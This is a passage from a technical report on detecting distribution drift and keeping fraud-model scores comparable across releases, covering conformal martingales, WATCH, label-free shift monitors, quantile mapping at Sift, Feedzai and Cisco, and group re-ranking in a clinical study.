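2. Compute its p-value, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were.
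3. Multiply the tester's wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5). The tester has to choose ε, a number between −1 and 1, before seeing p.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached a chosen level c.

A tester who expects strange cases chooses ε = −1. A p-value of 0.05 then multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. Without a change, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. Suppose that after a change, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The wealth then typically grows by 24% per case and reaches 100 after about 21 cases.

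*Ville's inequality*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states in general form, limits false alarms:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

To see why, suppose each tester stops betting when their wealth reaches c. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the average final wealth is at most 1. If a share π of all testers reach c, they contribute at least πc to that average, so π can't exceed 1/c. With an alarm level of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

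The drawback is that a tester who always chooses ε = −1 typically loses about 4% of their wealth per case when nothing has changed. The average wealth across testers still stays at 1, because a few lucky testers hold most of the money. After 1,000 cases without a change, the change in the example would take about 230 cases to detect instead of 21. Practical strategies therefore divide the wealth among several values of ε, including 0, which means not betting.

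The *Shiryaev-Roberts procedure* avoids the drain by starting a new tester with a wealth of 1 at every case and adding up all the testers' wealth. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches c, the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases. The method of Cobb and colleagues also controls this average, but it aims for an exact value rather than a minimum.

### WATCH: adapting to harmless shifts

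An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, address this by reweighting the reference cases to match the current inputs. If young patients become twice as common, for example, each young patient in the reference data counts double. WATCH runs two martingales side by side. One follows only the inputs, and once it detects a shift, the reweighting begins. The other follows the model's prediction errors. Together they suggest a cause:

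| Input martingale | Error martingale | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Harmless input drift |
| Rises | Alarm | Input drift too severe for reweighting |
| Stays low | Alarm | Real drift |

Prinster and colleagues tested the first case on a US survey of medical spending, with a shift in the inputs after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, and did so more often after the shift. An ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for slight changes in brightness, but did when the change was severe and affected 70% of the images.

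They also measured how many cases it took to detect real drift:

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | WATCH with Shiryaev-Roberts, 20,000 cases to a false alarm | Earlier error-tracking test, at most 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 102 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 156 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 |

The stricter guarantee delayed detection by 13% to 22% compared with Shiryaev-Roberts. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of the reweighting is fewer unnecessary alarms.

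The error martingale needs the true outcome of each case, which in card fraud is not yet known on the day of the payments. Only the input martingale could run that day, and it cannot distinguish a change caused by a sale from one caused by an attack.

The guarantee also needed a correction because the first four versions of the paper left out a condition. Prinster and colleagues found the gap when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The corrected theorem allows each new case to depend on which values came before it, but not on their order.

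### Tests for harmful shifts without labels

Setting a detector's false-alarm rate on unchanged data does not control how often it reacts to harmless changes. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests of monitors on a model that estimates the state of a radio channel, with every monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate under familiar conditions. Under new conditions that barely affected the model's accuracy, a monitor of its internal activations raised an alarm in 59% of windows. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised an alarm in only 9% of harmless windows and in 82% of harmful ones.

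In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan train a second model on labelled data to predict how wrong the main model will be on a given input. They choose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at most 20% of the cases above it actually have low errors. In use, the monitor counts the cases above the cut-off, subtracts the share of mistaken flags measured before deployment, and allows for sampling error. It raises an alarm when the result is higher than it was on the original data.

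On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected only 48% of harmful shifts but raised very few false alarms.

The limit on false alarms holds only if mistaken flags do not become more common after deployment, which a team can't check without labels. The second model also uses only the inputs, so it would miss the gang in the gift-card example. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce an observed shift on older cases with known outcomes and measure the model's performance on them. They treat population changes and data faults separately, which helps a team decide what to repair. Because their method relies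 on old outcomes, it can't reveal a new kind of fraud either.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by using a few true labels. At each step, its monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Another model predicts the missing labels, and the true labels are used to correct that model's bias. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled cases. A label-free monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm.

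Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the labels. A bank could get labels by having analysts review a small random sample of payments each day. Customer disputes arrive too late and are too unrepresentative to use instead.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a newer monitor for models such as TabPFN, which take a table of labelled examples and predict new rows without further training. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small set of labelled cases. These aims conflict when the batch resembles the labelled cases, so the error on those cases stays high, but the model can achieve both when the batch is very different. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the error is unusually *low* compared with K calibration runs on normal data.

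On 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and was better at ignoring harmless ones. Its chance of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration runs, or 6% with α at 5% and 99 runs. This limit applies to a single batch, so false alarms still accumulate with daily use. Nguyen and colleagues also used data they knew had shifted to help choose some settings for their main comparison, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover those results. Their proof that CALD detects harmful shifts applies only to extreme ones, and none of the ten datasets they checked met its condition.

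### When the data are not exchangeable

The guarantees of Cobb and colleagues and of conformal martingales assume that the data come from one fixed distribution until the change. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, show how badly a guarantee can fail when that assumption does not hold. They studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a series at every step, so consecutive outcomes share 95 of their 96 values. In simulations without any change, Ville's inequality allowed false alarms in about 3 of 60 runs. False alarms occurred in 2 or 3 runs when the outcomes did not overlap and in 58 or 59 when they did.

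SAMM's overlapping windows give its drift signal the same structure. A team that wants Ville's guarantee should therefore compute the martingale from the scores of individual payments. If payments differ between day and night, even those scores are not exchangeable, and the martingale may eventually raise an alarm because of the normal daily cycle. Cobb and colleagues' thresholds have the same weakness, because their simulation draws reference cases in random order, which removes any daily cycle.

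A release changes the score distribution and makes the old reference scores obsolete, so both kinds of monitor lose their guarantee if they track the scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports false-alarm rates between 2% and 10% for one monitoring system across several classifiers. The width of each classifier's normal score distribution did not explain the differences, so rescaling the old threshold may not be enough.

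### How much data a restart needs

Seldon's *Online Drift Detection on the Wine Quality Dataset* recommends giving the detector by Cobb and colleagues about ten times as many reference cases as the expected number of cases before a false alarm. If a fraud team accepts one false alarm every 100 days and the monitor checks every payment, the team needs 1,000 days of reference data, however many payments arrive each day. The team needs fewer days if the monitor checks only a small random sample of each day's payments and the reference data includes all payments. The table applies this to the largest and smallest of Feedzai's test datasets.

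| Payments checked per day | Reference payments needed | Days to collect, B2 | Days to collect, A1 | Time to fill a window of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 days' worth | 1,000 | 1,000 | Minutes |
| 400 | 400,000 | 10 | 81 | 6 hours |
| 40 | 40,000 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 days |

Checking fewer payments shortens the restart but slows detection. Seldon's rule may require more reference data than necessary, since the synthetic experiment came close to its target of 1,024 on average with only 1,000 reference cases. A tenth of these amounts might therefore be enough for independent data, though an individual detector could miss its target by more.

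A conformal martingale needs far less. Its guarantee holds from the first case after a restart, but it needs some cases from before a change to compare with later ones. Because new cases join the comparison, the evidence fades as they come to outnumber the old ones. For a small shift, the logarithm of the wealth can grow to about nI at most, where n is the number of cases before the change and I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions. Reaching the alarm level c therefore requires

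$$n \ge \frac{\ln c}{I}$$

For the two example histograms with a PSI of 0.067, I is about 0.036, so an alarm level of 100 needs at least 130 payments from before the change. With 1,300 payments from before the change, a perfect tester would raise the alarm about 140 payments after it. B2 collects 1,300 payments in under an hour, but an hour's payments don't represent a whole day or a weekend. So in a busy stream, the time needed to cover a normal week matters more than the number of payments.

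Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, report good control of false alarms with as few as 30 reference cases. At each step, their monitor chooses a feature that it expects to have increased, and bets on the difference between the new case and the reference average:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t), \qquad r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i)$$

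M is the total wealth under the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, λ the size of the bet, f the chosen feature, X the new case and Z₁ to Zₘ the reference cases. The monitor may learn f from all past cases in the stream but not from the reference cases, because it could exploit their peculiarities. On three real text and image datasets, including notes from an AI system that documents medical visits, monitors that learned this way detected shifts faster than fixed ones.

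The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of reference cases grows, and 30 seems risky for a fraud team that wants years between false alarms. If half of all payments have some property, its share among 30 reference payments is typically off by 9 percentage points. If the share is 9 points too low, a monitor that keeps betting on an increase can keep winning even though the data have not changed. With bets of a suitable size and an alarm level of 5,000, it would raise a false alarm after a few hundred payments.

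Frequent releases also weaken Ville's guarantee, because the test restarts with each release and the guarantee covers each run separately. With an alarm level of 100 and monthly releases, the limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 1% for a single run to about 11% over a year.

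## Keeping scores comparable across releases: Sift, Feedzai and Cisco

A bank that blocks every payment with a fraud score above 0.9 might be blocking the riskiest 1% of payments. After the next release, the same rule could block 5% and flood the analysts with false alarms, or block 0.1% and let fraud through. The new model may well rank payments better than the old one, but the rule fails because scores above 0.9 now cover a different share of payments. *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example to explain how Feedzai releases new models.

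The bank could choose a new threshold at each release, but a company that sells fraud scores may have hundreds of clients, who keep their thresholds in their own software. Correia and colleagues report that coordinating threshold changes takes so much work that weaker old models stay in use. Sift, Feedzai and Cisco therefore adjust the scores instead of the thresholds. Their main tool is *quantile mapping*, an order-preserving transformation that gives one model's scores a chosen distribution, such as that of the previous model. In credit scoring, too, business users very often want a new score scaled to match one they already use, according to *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025).

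### Sift: a new model with the old model's scores

Sift sells fraud scores to online businesses, which use them to block orders or ban users. Its engineers choose between models mainly by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks cases, so a release that improves the AUC can still change how many orders customers block. Sift's *Models in Disguise* (2017) describes a way to release the better model without this side effect:

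$$\text{public score} = F_{\text{old}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{new}}(\text{raw score})\big)$$

F_new gives the share of the new model's scores at or below the raw score. The inverse of F_old then finds the old model's score with the same share at or below it. For example, suppose the two models have these distributions:

| Share of payments with a higher score | Old model's score | New model's raw score |
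|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Without a map, a threshold of 0.9 flags 1% of payments under the old model and 5% under the new one. The map turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.98 into 0.90, so the threshold flags 1% again. These are the payments the new model scores highest, and they may differ from the old model's top 1%.

Both steps of the formula preserve order, so a payment that scored higher than another before the mapping still does afterwards. The mapping therefore doesn't change the new model's AUC or its trade-off between catching fraud and flagging legitimate payments. However, the customer's old threshold may no longer be the best point on that trade-off. Sift notes, for example, that a customer with a better model might prefer to raise the threshold for automatic blocking.

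Sift had considered simpler remedies. Blending slowly from the old model to the new one would only postpone the need for new thresholds, and customers might have to change them several times during the transition. Letting customers stay on an old version until they were ready would mean constant small migrations for them. Turning scores into true fraud probabilities would change the meaning of every score and require a very large labelled sample, because few cases have high scores.

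Sift also rejected live percentiles, under which a score of 99 would mean an order looked riskier than 99% of recent orders. The share of orders above a threshold would then stay the same even when it should change. In Sift's example, a business launches a product that attracts fraudsters, and its fraud rate rises from 0.95% to 1.5%. A rule that blocks scores above 99 still blocks only 1% of orders. Even if the model ranked every fraudulent order above every honest one, a third of the fraud would get through.

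For the same reason, Sift computes the map once, when it switches models, and then freezes it. If an attack later doubles the share of high raw scores, the share of high public scores doubles too. Sift wants the score distribution to change when the traffic changes, but not when it releases a new model.

Some customers evidently wanted percentiles anyway, so Sift (2023) introduced them alongside the ordinary score. A team could then block or review, say, the top 2% of cases and keep a steady workload. The percentile covers the last 1, 5, 7 or 10 days. On its help page, Sift repeats its old objection. If a rule blocks orders above the 95th percentile and an attack moves that percentile from a score of 80 to 82, suspicious orders scoring 81 go through. In a quiet period the percentile might fall to 78, and the rule would block orders that used to pass. Sift recommends combining a percentile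 rule with a fixed score threshold to catch what the percentile misses during an attack.

### Does the map need 300,000 scores?

To compute the map, Sift has to estimate both distributions:

1. While the old model is in use, Sift counts its scores in narrow bins. After 300,000 scores, it stores the distribution permanently.
2. It runs the new model on live traffic without acting on the scores, a practice called *shadow scoring*.
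3. After enough shadow scores, it stores the new model's distribution as well.
4. It computes the map from the two distributions and freezes it.
5. The new model starts to supply the public scores, with the map applied.

The figure of 300,000 comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of an estimated distribution at all thresholds at once. If Fₙ is the estimate of F from n independent scores, then

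$$P\Big(\sup_x |F_n(x) - F(x)| > c\Big) \le 2e^{-2nc^2}$$

Sift allowed an error c of 0.25 percentage points and a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. Its formula omits the factor of 2, which is correct only for errors in one direction, and gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.0025²), or about 295,000 scores. The two-sided formula gives ln(80)/(2 × 0.0025²), or about 350,000. With 300,000 scores, the chance of an error larger than c in either direction is at most 4.7%.

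This slip matters little in practice, because the inequality has to cover the middle of the distribution, where errors are largest, but customers block or review only the top few percent. At a threshold that flags 1% of orders, two samples of 300,000 keep the error, including that from estimating each distribution, within about 0.05 percentage points 19 times out of 20.

Sift tried the method in spring 2017, when it moved some important customers to custom models. It reports that the remapped distributions matched the old ones very closely, and provides graphs but no error figures. Sift received a US patent in July 2019 for keeping scores stable when customers move between types of model.

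### SafetyNet: checking a release before launch

Even large customers take a while to produce 300,000 scores, so Sift used the map only for major changes. For routine retraining, it checked which customers a release would affect. Dadok (2018), in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?*, describes this check, which compares the share of scores above each threshold s:

$$\theta(s) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(s)} - 1$$

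SafetyNet uses the relative change because it reflects the analysts' workload. If a review queue grows by one percentage point of traffic, the analysts have 5% more work when it started at 20%, but three times as much work when it started at 0.5%.

Sift often doesn't know a customer's thresholds, so SafetyNet calculates θ at every whole number from 0 to 100, the range of Sift's scores. It also calculates a confidence interval and reports a problem only if the entire interval lies outside the range Sift considers acceptable. Sift then either remaps the scores or warns the customer before the launch, providing a table of suggested new thresholds and, if possible, an explanation of the shift.

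The confidence interval prevents false warnings, but it also makes the check weak for small customers. Suppose Sift accepts changes of up to 20%, and a release raises the share of scores above a threshold from 0.5% to 0.75%. With 10,000 scores from each model, the 95% interval for the increase runs from 5% to 114%. This includes increases below 20%, so SafetyNet would report nothing, although the best estimate is a 50% increase in work. With 100,000 scores from each model, the interval runs from 34% to 68%, so SafetyNet would report the problem.

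Some of this imprecision is avoidable. SafetyNet runs the two models on different events, so chance differences between the events add noise. If both models scored the same 10,000 orders and agreed on 40 of the highest-scoring ones, the interval would shrink to between 21% and 86%, just enough for a warning. Shadow scoring provides such paired scores but requires running both models on the same events.

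A Sift patent, *Systems and methods detecting and mitigating anomalous shifts*, describes a stricter launch check that blocks a release if the two score distributions overlap too little. But overlap is a poor measure of the effect on customers. If 1% of orders move from just below a threshold to just above it, the distributions still overlap by 99%, but a queue that received 0.5% of orders now receives 1.5%. SafetyNet would detect this change more easily because it checks each threshold separately.

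### MUSE: one target for every client and release

Feedzai's MUSE also uses quantile mapping, but it normally maps every model's scores to the same target distribution instead of matching the old model's. A client requests a score for a purpose such as card fraud, without naming a model version, and Feedzai decides which model to use. Feedzai can therefore replace the model without the client having to change anything.

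The map is a series of straight lines between stored quantiles. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be quantiles of the new model's scores for one client, and r₁, r₂ and so on the same quantiles of the target distribution. For a raw score y between sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁, the mapped score is

$$T(y) = r_i + (y - s_i)\,\frac{r_{i+1} - r_i}{s_{i+1} - s_i}$$

When the old model from the earlier table is the target, a raw score of 0.94 maps to 0.825. The raw score is halfway between 0.90 and 0.98, so the mapped score is halfway between 0.75 and 0.90.

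Each client needs its own map because the same model gives different score distributions for different customers. Correia and colleagues derive how many unlabelled payments this takes. If a threshold should flag a share a of payments, the actual share flagged by an estimate from n payments has a standard deviation of about √(a(1 − a)/n). To keep the relative error below δ with 95% confidence, the team needs

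$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-a)}{\delta^2 a}$$

For an alert rate of 1% and a relative error of 10%, this comes to about 38,000 payments. The table shows the waiting times under this rule for B2 and A1, SAMM's largest and smallest test datasets.

| Requirement | Payments needed | Days in B2 | Days in A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% alert rate, within a tenth | 3,500 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1% alert rate, within a tenth | 38,000 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
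| 0.1% alert rate, within a tenth | 384,000 | 9.5 | 78 |
| Sift's rule, all thresholds | 300,000 | 7.4 | 61 |

Correia and colleagues say that clients typically use alert rates between 0.1% and 1%, so the third row matters for the strictest ones. The rule also assumes that later traffic looks the same, so even in B2 the payments should cover a normal week.

During shadow scoring, MUSE sends each live request to both the current model and its intended successor, but returns only the current model's score to the client. Feedzai stores the new model's scores, checks their distribution and the response time, and then changes a routing rule to put the new model into use.

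### What MUSE's errors looked like in production

A new client has no past scores from which to compute a map. MUSE starts with a default map, based on the scores that the models gave their own training data. Correia and colleagues describe a client that used the default for 15 days, with more than a million transactions and an ensemble of eight models. They compared the share of scores in each tenth of the scale with the target:

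| Score | No map | Default map | Client's own map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | +43% | – | – |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | −100% | – | −1.5% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | −100% | – | +11% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | −100% | +207% | +7.1% |
| 0.9 to 1 | −100% | +1691% | – |

A dash means Correia and colleagues quote no figure. Without a map, all scores were below 0.1, so a threshold above 0.1 would have flagged nothing. The scores were probably this low partly because MUSE corrects them before it combines models. Feedzai leaves most legitimate payments out of the training data to speed up learning, and this makes raw scores too high. If a model trained on only 2% of the legitimate payments gives a score of 0.5, the correction reduces it to about 0.02.

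The default map caused the opposite problem. Its error of 1691% means about 18 times as many payments as intended scored above 0.9. A client that expected to block one payment in a thousand at that threshold would have blocked almost one in 55. Feedzai could have replaced the default sooner, because at this client's rate of about 67,000 transactions a day, the sample-size rule requires less than a day of data for a 1% alert rate and six days for 0.1%.

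Another client's ensemble grew from two models to three. Correia and colleagues compared the old ensemble over the three months before the update with the new one over the three months after. They also calculated what would have happened if Feedzai had kept the old map, but they contradict themselves about the result. The caption of their graph says that keeping the old map would have caused too many alerts for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, while the text says too few.

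With the old map, the lowest tenth of the scale contained about 35% more payments than the target, and every other tenth contained fewer. The errors in the first client's unmapped scores imply that the target places about 70% of payments in the lowest tenth. If the client with the old map had the same target, only about 6% of its payments would have scored above 0.1 instead of 30%, and it would have missed fraud.

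With its own map, the new ensemble stayed close to the target, as the old one had. It also caught 1.1 percentage points more fraud at a false-positive rate of 1%. Part of that gain may come from changes in the fraud itself, since the two ensembles apparently handled different months. Correia and colleagues say MUSE brought the release forward by ten weeks because the client didn't have to adjust its thresholds. They don't explain how they got this figure, but it is plausible if several organisations have to agree on a date.

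Feedzai (2026) states in its marketing that a threshold set for the riskiest 0.1% "will always trigger exactly 0.1% of alerts", which is more than these results support. With the default map, a new client's alert rate can be far off, and even with a map fitted to 384,000 of the client's own payments, it could be off by a tenth. A change in the client's traffic can cause larger errors until someone refits the map.

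### Cisco: a fixed scale for false positives

Cisco's security models detect attacks that change quickly, while legitimate traffic changes slowly. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, therefore uses only benign traffic to set the score scale. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that a threshold flags. Cisco's *Consistent security model deployment with FPR calibration* gives the example of a customer who accepts one false positive in 1,000 benign requests. Retraining should not change that rate to one in 200 or one in 20,000 without the customer's knowledge.

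For each release, the method sorts the new model's scores on benign cases, estimates the false-positive rate at each score, and maps that rate to a fixed scale. For example, a calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a rate of 0.1%. A company might then block requests that score above 0.5 and only record those between 0.1 and 0.5.

The table combines the scale, the results of a test, and Berlin's rule for the number of benign cases, n ≈ 4/(r²p), where p is the false-positive rate and r is the relative error.

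| Calibrated score | Intended false-positive rate | Cases needed, within 50% | Cases needed, within 10% | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 160 | 4,000 | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1,600 | 40,000 | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 16,000 | 400,000 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 160,000 | 4 million | 0.0093% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% | 1.6 million | 40 million | – |

The 40,000 cases required for a rate of 1% are close to Feedzai's 38,000 because both rules describe the same sampling error. Berlin also corrects a small bias in how rates are assigned to the highest scores. For a rate of 0.1% and 50,000 benign cases, the correction changes the estimate by 0.6%, while random variation can change it by 28% in either direction, so more data would help far more than a better curve.

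The measured rates come from a public set of 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. Berlin trained a simple model on 30% of them, fitted the scale to 59,706 other benign payments and measured the false-positive rates on the remaining 139,315. The relative error was at most 2.3% for rates from 0.1% to 10%, and 7.2% at 0.01%.

The method would usually produce larger errors than these. With samples of this size, chance alone typically produces an error of about 5% at a rate of 1%, 15% at 0.1% and 49% at 0.01%. The measurement at 0.01% is based on only 13 flagged payments, and Berlin's confidence interval for it runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin used a single random split, and a different split would probably give larger errors.

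One result also conflicts with a limitation Berlin states, that 24 of the 59,706 benign payments share the highest score. Any threshold that flags one of those 24 flags them all, so the lowest possible false-positive rate above zero is 0.04%. Yet the results list a rate of 0.01% on the same payments. One of these figures must be wrong or come from another model.

More importantly, the test did not include a model release. Berlin calibrated one model once, on payments from the same period as the test payments. The test shows that the scale works when benign traffic stays the same, but not that a second model would keep the same scale.

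Shire and Kim (2026) provide better evidence on releases in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. A guardrail probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to flag harmful prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates, using two datasets for two of the updates.

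The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC moved by at most 0.0058 in any test, so a team that checked only the ranking would have missed these changes. In the nine tests of the study's first phase, Shire and Kim ran the stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This required no new labels and followed the same principle as Cisco's method, although they changed the threshold instead of the scores.

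### Frozen maps, refitted maps and real drift

Because the map is frozen between releases, every change in the traffic can affect the number of alerts, and even a popular sale can produce more than the analysts can handle. Refitting the map to recent traffic would bring the number of alerts back to normal, but it would also do this during an attack.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day and reviews the 1,000 that score above 0.9. An attack adds 1,000 fraudulent payments with similar scores. With a frozen map, the analysts receive 2,000 payments. If the bank refits the map to the attack traffic, they receive 1,010, which is 1% of the new total. The other 990 suspicious payments now score below 0.9, although the payments and the model's raw scores for them haven't changed.

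Feedzai currently updates a map when it deploys a model. Correia and colleagues plan to have a drift monitor also trigger refits between releases. This seems unwise unless a person checks the cause first, because a monitor that correctly detected an attack would trigger a refit that hides it. They criticise the competitors Stripe and Kount for tying scores to the probability of fraud, since an attack then produces more alerts than analysts can handle. But MUSE with a frozen map also produces more alerts during an attack. It can keep the number of alerts constant only by refitting, which gives it the weakness that Sift found in percentiles.

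Refitting only at releases doesn't fully avoid the problem. Suppose growing fraud has raised the share of payments scoring above 0.9 from 1% to 2% since the last release. If Feedzai fits the next map to recent traffic and the usual target, the share returns to 1%. Half the alerts disappear on the day of the release, even if the new model is identical to the old one. Sift's method can have the same effect, because it may record the old model's scores months before the new model's.

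A team can avoid this by running both models on the same recent payments and mapping the new scores to the old model's *current* distribution. In the example, 2% of payments would score above 0.9 both before and after the release. However, the scale slowly moves away from any fixed target, so 0.9 no longer marks the same share of payments for every client.

The results from MUSE are some evidence that a frozen map can last from one release to the next, so frequent refits may be unnecessary. For the client whose ensemble grew, both the old and the new map stayed close to the target for three months. However, this was one client, and the period may have been calm.

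Cisco's scale reduces the conflict because refitting it to benign traffic doesn't lower an attack's scores, but the team has to know which traffic is benign. Treating all recent payments as benign would badly distort the scale at low false-positive rates. In Berlin's data, fraud makes up 0.172% of payments, and the model catches 83% of it at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A threshold set at the top 0.1% of all payments could catch at most 58% of the fraud, because there are more fraudulent payments than places above the threshold. A bank could score older payments whose outcomes it knows, but then it would miss recent changes in honest customers' behavior. Cisco says that the method doesn't replace fresh benign data or drift monitoring.

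Quantile mapping also prevents a release from causing the kind of drift-monitor spike that SAMM produced in B2, provided the map gives the new model's scores the same distribution as the old model's. Even a map fitted to 38,000 payments would add only 0.00003 to the Jensen-Shannon divergence with ten bins, less than half of B2's sampling noise. The alarm threshold may still be wrong afterwards, because the map matches the average distribution but not its daily fluctuations.

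After a refit, however, the mapped scores for recent traffic return to their usual distribution. If the map keeps adapting, a monitor that tracks these scores will show little drift no matter how much the traffic changes. A team that refits between releases should therefore monitor the raw scores or the inputs.

### Groups that move while the total stays the same

A map controls how many payments exceed a threshold, but not which ones. Sift points out that some groups' scores have to change for a new model to improve on the old one. If the new model learns that a certain email domain attracts fraudsters, customers with that domain should get higher scores. The overall map doesn't show whether such a shift is an improvement or an unwanted side effect.

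FICO's *Rank Distillation* gives an example from card fraud. Banks often combine a score threshold with other conditions, such as blocking foreign cash withdrawals over $200 if the score exceeds 800. If the new model gives the same withdrawals a score of 600, the rule no longer blocks them, even though other cases take their place above 800. In one comparison, FICO looked at *chip fallback*, where a payment terminal reads the magnetic stripe because the chip fails. Ordinary retraining put 150% more of these payments in the top 1% of scores.

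FICO's remedy, called rank distillation, is to penalise the new model during training for departing from the old model's scores. With this penalty, the top 1% contained only 5% more chip-fallback payments than before. The new model was slightly less accurate than one trained without the penalty, but FICO argues that the bank still gains because its rules keep working. That argument depends on the old scores being worth preserving, since the penalty also discourages the new model from correcting the old model's mistakes.

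*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) shows how large such shifts can be. The study used 78,475 emergency department visits to simulate two updates to a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which patients the hospital will admit. One update retrained the model on the same kinds of data as before. The other added laboratory results, which were available for 83% of the visits. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest scores, so the total number of alerts stayed the same, as it would with a perfect quantile map.

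| Model | Admitted patients flagged, no lab results | All admitted patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the same data | 18.8% | 35.9% |
| With laboratory results added | 4.2% | 38.4% |
| With results added and separate thresholds | 18.7% | 38.1% |

The laboratory results helped overall, but patients without them almost disappeared from the list. In an average test set, the list included about 38 of 889 patients without results who were later admitted, compared with 167 after ordinary retraining. At a second hospital, the share of these patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Siddappa and colleagues had written down their hypothesis before training any models on the second hospital's data.

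The main cause was that the model learned to treat a missing test as a sign of low risk. When Siddappa and colleagues gave the model a record of whether each patient had been tested, but not the results, the share flagged still fell to 9.6%. When they replaced the results with random numbers and left out whether the patient had been tested, the share hardly changed.

The lower scores were more accurate on average. The hospital admitted 22.7% of the patients without results, while the retrained model had predicted 33.9% and the model with laboratory data predicted 26.7%. But the model with laboratory data was no better at identifying *which* untested patients needed admission. It mostly moved tested patients ahead of them. This is arguably an efficient use of a limited list, because for every untested patient it lost, the list gained about three tested ones who were later admitted. But an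 early alert may be most useful for a patient whom nobody has examined closely yet. Doctors may also order tests because they already expect to admit someone, in which case the model partly duplicates their judgment.

Training the new model to agree with the old one helped only partly. A method that penalises changes in the order of patients raised the share of untested patients flagged from 4.2% to 11.3% and reduced the model's accuracy. This suggests that rank distillation, which works similarly, may not protect every group when a release adds a new data source.

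Separate thresholds for tested and untested patients worked better. Siddappa and colleagues gave untested patients the same share of the list they had after ordinary retraining. This added about 130 admitted patients without results to the list and removed about 170 with results. A scoring company could get the same effect by fitting a separate quantile map for each group. At the first hospital, however, the list still flagged 11.7% of the untested Black patients who were later admitted, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining, because the fix set the overall share for untested patients but not how it was divided among racial groups.

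The study simulated updates on past records, so it measured missed alerts, not harm to patients. Before a release, a team can still count alerts by group during shadow scoring, before anyone acts on the new scores. SafetyNet's comparison would work for this if the groups are large enough. To estimate a 1% alert rate to within a tenth of its value for a group that makes up 5% of payments, the team needs 38,000 payments from that group, or 760,000 in total. Collecting that many takes 19 days in B2 and about five months in A1.

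## Was it the model or the world? Sepsis alerts and hosted language models

A drift signal alone can't show whether the cases or the model changed. A bank knows when it has released a new fraud model, but monitors also raise alarms on days without a release. In spring 2020, a sepsis model in US hospitals began to raise many more alerts because the patients had changed. When a company rents a language model over the internet, the provider can change the model while the company's requests stay the same.

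### The Epic sepsis model in spring 2020

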